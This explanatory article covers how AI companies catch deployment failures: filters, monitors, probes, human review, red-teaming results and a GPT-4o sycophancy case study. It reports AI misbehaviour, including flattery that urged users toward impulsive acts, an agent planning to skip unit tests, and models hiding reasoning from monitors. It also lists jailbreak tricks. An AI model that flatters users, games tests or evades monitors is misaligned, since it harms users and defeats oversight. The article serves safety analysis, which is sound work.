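# What caught AI deployment failures: output filters, human review or understanding of the model

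## The safeguards around a deployed model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public through chat products and to other firms through programming interfaces (APIs). Many models now also work as agents that run commands, open websites and edit files. Researchers call it misuse when a person sets out to do damage with a model's help, and misalignment when the model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Companies try to limit both with safeguards, which range from programs that check requests, replies and actions to staff who read the records afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that developers typically use several of these safeguards together rather than relying on any one.

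Almost none of these safeguards requires anyone to understand how the model works inside. Interpretability research seeks that understanding by trying to work out what a model's internal states represent and how they produce its behaviour. Its supporters hope it will expose dangerous behaviour that checks on text would miss. It competes with work on better filters for the same money, so funders of safety research have reason to ask which safeguards have stopped harm and how that should affect their budgets.

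### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a model to write a program that finds and breaks into machines with a known flaw on a company's network. The customer could be a security tester working for that company or a thief. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, focuses on cyber misuse partly because harmful prompts in this area look so much like ordinary defensive work. AI companies arrange their checks differently and run several at once, but they usually check the customer's account first.

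**Account checks and usage limits.** The company can use a customer's payment details, usage pattern and sometimes verified identity to decide whether to refuse the account, cap the number of requests or cut the customer off. Under its usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access. A company can also relax its other checks for customers it has vetted. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it lets some users work without its output filters after staff have examined the organisation's legitimacy and information security. But account data reveal little about a customer's purpose, since a tester and a thief can both pay by card, and one person can spread a job over several accounts.

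An **input filter** is a separate classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) that examines the request. In OpenAI's description of its image generator, a monitor checks all the text and images that go in and blocks generation if any of them violates policy. A filter can also trigger a milder response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a classifier that detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, after which the system adds cautionary instructions to the standing text that the model receives before the conversation. An input filter examines only the request, which people can disguise. Common tricks, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, include switching language, putting the question in a play script and replacing telling words with innocuous ones. A harmful task is even harder to recognise when someone has split it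 into harmless-looking steps.

**Trained refusal.** If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, though a refusal by itself alerts nobody. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI described this general sort of training, which it called alignment, as the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. The model can use the whole conversation but cannot check the customer's story, and the thief can copy the tester's word for word. According to the Frontier Model Forum, rephrasing a request can get round refusal training, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

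**Chain-of-thought monitor.** Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A chain-of-thought monitor is a model or program that reads this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so it may catch a plan before the model carries it out. In August 2026 OpenAI described monitors that evaluate Astra's reasoning and trigger a security response to review and interrupt risky activity. The weakness of this approach is that the monitor can read only what the model writes down. More sophisticated models may learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning while they pursue something else, and careless training could make this more likely.

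An **output filter** is a separate classifier that examines what the model writes or is about to do, and can block it. Some output filters score the reply as the model produces it and cut it off partway. A disguised request that gets past the input filter may still be caught here, because the reply has to contain the dangerous material in some usable form, though a customer can ask for the reply to be disguised too. The filter can't detect how the text is used afterwards, and working break-in code is the same whether a security tester or a thief receives it.

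An agent needs **action checks** as well as checks on its text. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to networks and files, restricts the agent whatever it is trying to do. A company can also require a person to approve certain commands. Monitors are more selective. A blocking monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, while an offline monitor reviews the record afterwards and can only raise an alert. Some products fall in between, such as the monitor described in OpenAI's customer guide *Misalignment monitoring*. It reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously, while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation, but an action already under way may well finish first. OpenAI warns that a flag does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. For the same reason, a monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 interrupts the agent's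 session but lets the user resume it after a false alarm. No action check covers commands that bypass the tools it is attached to, or their effects on somebody else's server.

**Stored logs.** Logs don't stop failures on their own, but any later investigation depends on them. Anthropic advises firms that build on its API to store an identifier with every call, and to consider one for every user, so that they can trace a violation to a person. However, many customers do not want a company to keep their conversations for privacy reasons, and reviewers cannot examine conversations that were not stored.

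An **offline monitor** analyses logs after the model's replies have been sent, and can find patterns that no single request shows. An influence operation, for example, may consist entirely of posts that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization, in which a system summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for account-level concerns. Although it is too late to block the replies, the company can still warn or ban the customer and use the case to improve its filters.

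**Human reviewer.** People handle ambiguous cases better than programs do, at least for now, and they can do nearly anything the company can do, including calling the police. But they are slow and few, and they mostly read what an automated system has already flagged. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity in the company's own research runs. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to *Control Room*, OpenAI's later description of its central stop system, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so nearly all of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding whether to act.

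Outsiders form a last, informal layer of safeguards. Anthropic pays rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer nearly all requests in a forbidden area. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of such jailbreaks.

### Activation probes and interpretability

Some monitors read numbers instead of text. As a model processes a passage, it represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers at every layer of its network. These numbers are its activations, and an activation probe is a small classifier that scores them for a chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful. In the simplest version the probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products and averages over the passage. For a passage of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w$, the score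 is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

A standard function then converts $s$, plus a constant, to a number between 0 and 1, and the system steps in if that number exceeds a threshold. The weights are learned from examples labeled harmful or harmless. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper about software that runs probes while a model is generating text, reports a small demonstration with a threshold of 0.5. A friendly comment about a recipe scored 0.025 and the model continued, while a crude insult scored 0.991 and the software stopped the model after one token. Those two comments were easy to tell apart, but on comments from outside the training set, probes of this kind ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one only about 82% to 85% of the time.

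Probes are popular because they add little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra work is the sum. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases at both ends of the scale and passed the uncertain ones to a full language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone with roughly one fiftieth of the computation, though the error bars were wide. The work has informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar order, starting with probes and moving up to a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

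A score can be good enough to trigger a block without showing what the model represents or why it is acting. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests detect anything beyond the words of the prompt and found that they do so "only partly". The probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts that their designers had built to defeat it. On an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Researchers can check for such reliance on surface features. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, compared its probes with crude rules based on prompt length and with probes that had random weights. Interpretability tries to establish what an internal state represents and how it leads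 to the behaviour, so that a researcher could explain why a model lied and perhaps recognise the next lie even when the reply looks innocent. Here, "model understanding" means knowledge of that kind. The line between model understanding and filtering is awkward to draw because many researchers count probes as interpretability. Kramár and colleagues list interpretability among their paper's keywords, although their probes serve as an input filter.

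### Misses and false alarms

Each of these detectors can be judged by its recall, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so a developer can reach almost any recall by accepting more false positives.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. In a hypothetical case, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 innocent ones, so a reviewer has to read about 112 flags to find one real case. This is why Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the heaviest weight when they set their thresholds, and why companies run detectors that need little computing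 power before those that need more. Even so, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its research runs took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate output. Recall and false positive rates measured in the laboratory also don't carry over to deployment. The 2026 study of harmful-request probes found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

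### Customer use, internal use and testing

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes between research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the safeguards differ at each stage.

When customers use a model, the whole sequence of safeguards above can be running. In internal use, a company's own staff work with the model, often before its release. Malicious outsiders are less of a concern there, but the model may have far more access. OpenAI employees, for example, can use models connected to the internet and to company systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

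A model may have weaker safeguards during testing than in deployment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. Developers also weaken safeguards on purpose when testing a model's capabilities, because the test would otherwise measure its filters. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards for this reason. Other tests leave the safeguards on and use a red team of people or programs to make the system fail so that the developer can fix its weaknesses.

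If a tester has switched off an output filter, a harmful action in that test is evidence about the sandbox, the logs and the staff, not about the filter. Dates matter for the same reason, because a monitor that caught nothing in the spring of 2026 may not have been running. Until that summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not apply it to every run in which a model could use tools. It then widened the coverage, and when it released Astra in September, it added misalignment monitoring to all outside use of that model that involves tools.

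## How to decide what caught a failure

Researchers who collect AI incidents usually classify them by cause or by harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports, held more than 1,200 cases by October 2025 and hosts several classification schemes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the two most prominent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, designed one to cover types of harm. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, is meant to identify technical causes by relating a system's purpose to how it worked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, and that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently.

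CSET has since studied how the harm comes about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the database. Three involve someone who means to do harm: the developer in *harm by design*, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people; a user of an otherwise legitimate system in *AI misuse*; and a hacker who exploits a weakness in the system itself in *attacks on AI systems*. The other three are unintentional: *AI failures*, such as errors and bias; *failures of human oversight*, where a person who should have overruled the system did not; and *integration harm*, where a system works as intended but does damage in its particular setting. For instance, Starbucks's scheduling program fitted shifts to predicted store traffic and left staff with unpredictable hours. AI failures played a part in 89 of a random sample of 200 incidents.

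Even when the mechanism is known, it can be unclear what caught the problem. One of the AI failures Hoffmann lists is an algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home-care hours to people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of the people in the scheme. People complained all along, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. Either the people who complained or the court could be said to have caught the failure.

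Official reporting forms come a little closer to recording what caught a failure. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report any failure or circumvention of their safeguards after a serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with fields for an incident's start, detection and end dates, but no field for what detected it.

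The best precedent comes from cloud computing. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) recorded detection, cause and fix separately for Microsoft's incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors found the rest. These figures are old, and most of the incidents were slow or failed services rather than bad output, so they are a poor guide to what catches harmful behaviour now. But it is useful to record cause and fix separately. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, while code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes, because engineers in a hurry often rolled the service back to an earlier version or used another quick remedy.

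### The setting and the four questions

The first step, before asking what caught a failure, is to record whether it happened in customer use, internal use or testing, along with the date and the safeguards that were running. The next is to decide where the incident begins and ends, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A workable rule is to treat repeated failures as one incident if they share a cause and a single response ended them. Without a rule like this, one faulty update that reached a million people could count as one case or a million.

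Then answer four questions.

1. **What gave the first signal?** This is whatever first told anyone that something was wrong, whether an automated alert or a colleague's hunch. Record who received it and whether they acted. If nobody did, record the later signal that led to action as well.
2. **What was the stopping layer?** This is whatever ended the harmful output or activity. Credit the person or program that made the decision. A filter that blocks a reply at a fixed threshold gets the credit itself, but if an employee reads an alert and presses a stop button, the employee gets it. The relevant date is when the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's draft form could mean either that or the date of the repair.
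3. **What explained the cause?** The explanation may come from logs, training data, the model's written reasoning or its activations, and quite often there isn't one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the web pages an agent visits, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. Several can apply at once. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and poor screening of the agent's inputs is a system factor. Only an explanation that draws on the model's internals counts as model understanding.
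4. **Had harm already occurred?** Say what the harm was, and how much of it came after the first signal. Definitions differ here. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. A filter's clean block could therefore appear in one collection and not in another. California's SB 53 covers some cases with no harm yet, such as a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially raises catastrophic risk, but not if an evaluation set out to provoke the deception.

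A single "caught by" label works only when the first three answers agree. Suppose an agent at a software firm starts copying customers' passwords to an outside server. An offline monitor raises an alert overnight, and an engineer reads it in the morning and revokes the agent's access. A week later, researchers find from the model's activations that it had treated a sentence on a web page as an instruction from its user. The company could truthfully credit its monitor, its staff or its interpretability team. Each choice would suggest a different way to spend money, and none would show that the passwords had leaked for hours before anyone acted. With four answers, a reader can see that detection was fast, the response was slow and the explanation came too late to help in this case, though it may prevent the next failure.

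### Grading the evidence

The same four answers can rest on strong or weak evidence, so each answer needs a grade.

- **A catch in real use** means that the safeguard met a failure that nobody had staged to test it. This is the best evidence, because it covers the dull parts of safety work too, such as whether anyone read the alert. If an agent accidentally breaks into a stranger's server during a test of its abilities, a catch still belongs here, since nobody planned the break-in. But the setting must read "testing", and the case can't support claims about customer use.
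- **A red-team result** is a real catch of a staged failure. The safeguard really did block the attack, or really did let it through. However, the testers chose the attacks, and criminals may choose others. Red-teaming is good for measuring how hard a safeguard is to beat and bad for estimating how often it prevents harm.
- **A replay test** is the reverse: the failure was real and the catch is hypothetical. Someone runs a monitor over the record of a past incident to see whether it would have raised an alert. The people running the test already know what happened, and may pick a monitor or a threshold that suits it. Even a fair replay leaves open whether staff would have acted on the alert, and how many false alarms the same threshold would have produced on ordinary traffic.
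- **A developer's bare statement** is a company's word that a safeguard stopped something, without details that anyone could check. It may be true, but it's weak evidence, since the company chooses which successes to mention.

A detailed post-mortem is better evidence than a bare statement, even though the developer wrote it. It gives dates and describes decisions, so employees and customers can contradict it if it is wrong. Companies also have little reason to invent mistakes.

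Each answer gets its own grade, rather than the incident as a whole, because public evidence is usually stronger for some answers than for others. Anyone can see that users complained on a certain day, but the only evidence for the cause may be the company's own statement. It also helps to follow the template by Sidhu and colleagues, in which reporters mark entries such as dates as known, estimated or unknown. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer and will be common for causes because, as Ezell and colleagues note, public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

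Two people should classify each case independently and compare results. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. Chen and colleagues reached 0.930 for causes and 0.893 for fixes, which is very high. But they went through several rounds of labelling and kept the best one, and they could read the engineers' own discussions of each incident. People who classify AI failures from blog posts and news stories should expect to agree less often.

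### Probes, written reasoning and refusals

Activation probes are the hardest case to classify because they read the model's internals but produce only a score. If a probe blocks a request, the probe is the stopping layer, and the explanation stays blank unless someone works out what the model was representing. Disagreement starts when someone totals the cases, because the block could count as a success for filters or for research on model internals.

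The simplest way to handle probes is to tally first signals and stopping layers twice. The **narrow count** treats probes as filters, and the **wide count** treats them as model understanding. The counts follow the same rules otherwise, so any gap between them shows how much a conclusion depends on how probes are classified.

The argument for the narrow count is that a text classifier making the same decisions could have replaced the probe. The incident would have gone the same way, and nobody would have known less about the model. Probes for harmful requests also respond partly to wording, as a text classifier can. A funder who pays for interpretability to learn why models misbehave does not learn this from a probe.

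Supporters of the wide count can reply that the replacement may not exist. A probe might detect something that never appears in the text, or cost little enough to run on every request. Probes also depend on research into what activations encode, so a funder who cut that research because "filters" were catching all the failures could prevent better filters from being developed. Both arguments seem right, but the narrow count is the better guide to whether anyone understood the model, and the wide count is the better guide to whether research on internals has been useful.

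Chain-of-thought monitors are easier to classify. They read text, so neither count treats them as model understanding. It is harder to decide how far to trust that text. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are small checks that a program works. Such a plan is a good first signal, but Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for such thoughts in training can lead it to hide the behaviour instead. Reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is therefore weak evidence that the model behaved well, and even a written confession may leave out the real cause. An explanation that rests only on written reasoning should stay marked "estimated" until something else confirms it, such as an experiment in which removing the supposed cause makes the behaviour disappear.

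When the model itself refuses or stops halfway through a task, the stopping layer is trained refusal. This gets its own category because it isn't a separate filter, and developers can train it without knowing how the model represents the request. The first signal will often be blank. Routine refusals should stay out of the tally because they are far too numerous and hardly any come with evidence that harm would have followed. A refusal is worth including if it ended harmful activity already under way.

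An agent may also stop merely because it has finished or has broken something. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer whose unintended changes left the computer unusable. If such damage ends an agent's work, the stopping layer is "none".

### A worked example: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, describes replies that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

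Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of the employees said that users in the trial preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

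The expert testers were less happy. According to OpenAI, some of them said the model felt "slightly off", but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries' sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion never reached the formal review. People inside OpenAI had still noticed a problem, and the company launched anyway because the users in the trial had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest miss was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the human checks.

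The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, then late on Sunday changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users got the old version back first, and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

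OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI wrote in a second post-mortem that it had added a reward in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Along with other changes, it wrote, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise describe teams going through the components of the update. Neither they nor OpenAI mention anyone examining the model's activations.

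The completed record looks like this:

| Field | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Customer use, April 24–29, 2025 | Known |
| First signal | Expert testers, before release; OpenAI launched anyway | Known; detailed post-mortem and employees' accounts, which differ on how clear the warning was |
| Signal that led to action | Users' complaints, which OpenAI reviewed along with usage data | Known; real use |
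| Stopping layer | OpenAI staff, who restored the previous version after a partial fix to the system prompt | Known; real use |
| Explanation | Review of how OpenAI had trained the update | Estimated; detailed post-mortem and employees' accounts |
| Had harm occurred? | Yes, sycophantic replies had reached the public; number of people injured unknown | Replies known from real use |
| Narrow and wide counts | Human judgement in both, since no probe played a part | Follows from the answers above |

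A few of these entries were judgement calls. The entry for the first signal is the testers' unease, although many people would put "users" because that unease stopped nothing. Putting "users" would suggest that OpenAI's main problem was detection, when its own staff had detected something and the decision afterwards was at fault. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, this order of events would also put the detection date before the start date, which is odd.

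The harm entry is deliberately cautious. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days meant wide exposure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but those cases involved more than one version of the model, and no evidence links a specific number of them to these few days.

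The boundary of the incident matters most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, so the rollback ended the April update but not the behaviour. If the incident were ChatGPT's sycophancy throughout that spring and summer, the first signal might be the strange emails that users sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. The best candidate for the stopping layer would be the August release of GPT-5, a less validating model. Either boundary is defensible if the record uses it throughout.

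Another way to decide is to go back and run tests on the model that failed. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Such tests were available in principle, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A bad score on the April update would show that a test could have detected the problem, but not that OpenAI would have delayed the launch. OpenAI might well have taken a bad score more seriously than its testers' hunches, though, since it trusted its metrics over its testers.

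### Common coding errors

Researchers call the work of assigning cases to categories coding. These are the mistakes most likely to distort the result:

- **Crediting the explanation with the catch.** OpenAI's review of its training explained the flattery after the company had already decided to withdraw the update. It caught nothing. The same goes for an interpretability study that accounts for a failure everyone already knows about, however good the study is.
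- **Inferring the cause from the fix.** A new system prompt reduced the flattery, but that doesn't mean the old prompt produced it. The Decoder cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour sits in its weights and prompting can't simply switch it off.
- **Crediting a safeguard for being present.** Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to look for cheating in English tests for British visas. It flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and they still threw out more than half of the flagged tests. The process included human review, but human review did not catch the failure.
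- **Treating an alert as a stop.** An offline monitor can supply the first signal but can't be the stopping layer. If its alert led someone to act, that person stopped the activity.
- **Counting a replay as a catch.** A monitor that would have flagged an incident did not flag it. Replay results need their own column, or a single well-studied failure could add a success for every monitor that someone later tries on it.
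- **Writing "no" for "unknown".** If a company doesn't mention a filter, the filter may have missed the failure, been switched off or not existed. Only the first of these is a miss.

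## Dangerous requests blocked by classifiers

AI companies apply their strictest filters to biological, chemical and cyber misuse, where one detailed answer could help someone do great damage. Most of the public evidence on how well these filters work comes from red-teaming and other staged tests.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's early design is the best documented, although the company has since replaced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution" of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Their rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests covering all the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers produced more examples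 by translating and rewording these, and had a model invent new attacks. They then trained two classifiers, also language models, on this material and a pool of ordinary harmless text. To cover a new threat, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attempts.

One classifier screens requests and the other screens replies. The output classifier produces a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful.

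To test prototype classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their reports answered all ten questions, even though the graders accepted half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

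The prototype that the red team had spent two months attacking was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, many more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against one with them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. This increase was not statistically significant.

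In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader gave participants quick feedback and Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week. Still, a similar amount of effort had produced no universal jailbreak against the prototype. Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak depends a lot on who the testers are and on how many harmless requests the filter is allowed to refuse.

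### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from attacks that had beaten the first design. In some of these, the reply looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request. Two of the attacks also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%, so anyone using them would have received much worse advice. But the gap between the two results suggests that a better-designed attack might reduce accuracy less.

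The researchers rebuilt the system in stages:

1. **Judge the reply together with the request.** An "exchange classifier" scores the request first and then keeps scoring the reply in the light of it. This made disguised replies easier to spot, but the system cost 50% more to run than the first design.
2. **Put a cheap classifier in front.** A model about a third of the size screens everything and passes roughly 10% of exchanges to the larger classifier. A flag at the first stage only triggers a closer look, so the first stage can afford to be oversensitive. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4, though much of that came from newer models and more efficient software.
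3. **Replace the cheap classifier with an activation probe.** By the researchers' estimate, a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

The probe was trained on labels for whole exchanges, but it has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that paragraph. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful, so that it could still score the opening as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a flag.

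In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two raw scores are then combined:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone on a fixed set of past jailbreaks, apparently because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared all four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

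| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about 23.7% for the first design.

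The improvement in false refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

There is some evidence that the newer systems are more robust than the first design. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but the first design's rate would have produced only three or four, so the difference could be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, where the first design's rate predicts about 19. Luck is a less likely explanation for that difference, although the questions and payments also changed between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty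 program for the version without a probe also found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question, but expert red-teamers outside the program then found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

### The base-rate problem

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but dangerous requests are rarer still. If 10 million requests include 100 dangerous ones, a filter with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 95 of them and blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct. In general, if a share $p$ of requests is dangerous, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

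$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is as small as one in 100,000, improving recall from 95% to 100% barely changes this share, but cutting $f$ by a factor of ten raises it almost tenfold.

A second stage can reduce $f$, but only if it can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones among those the first stage escalates. Suppose an oversensitive first stage, with 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate, escalates 99 dangerous requests and about 500,000 harmless ones. If the second stage catches 96% of the dangerous requests that reach it and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, the system catches 95 dangerous requests and blocks only about 500 harmless ones.

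However, those 500,000 are the harmless requests that look most like dangerous ones, such as virology homework and security audits. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of general traffic will wrongly block a larger share of these. If it blocks 2% of them, the system is back to 10,000 false alarms.

| Arrangement (hypothetical, 10 million requests) | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Correct share of blocks | Requests the costly classifier must check |
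|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 of 100 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 million |
| Two stages, second wrongly blocks 0.1% of what it checks | 95 of 100 | about 500 | 16% | about 500,000 |
| Two stages, second wrongly blocks 2% of what it checks | 95 of 100 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 500,000 |

So a second stage reliably saves computing power, but it may or may not reduce false alarms for customers. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured on a month of real traffic, 10 million requests would lead to about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If 100 of those requests were dangerous and the system caught every one, 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests are actually dangerous, and Anthropic may not know either.

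### Google's and OpenAI's versions

Long prompts were the main problem for Kramár and colleagues' cyber probes for Gemini. A simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because one dangerous sentence among 900,000 tokens hardly changes the average. Their preferred design, which takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

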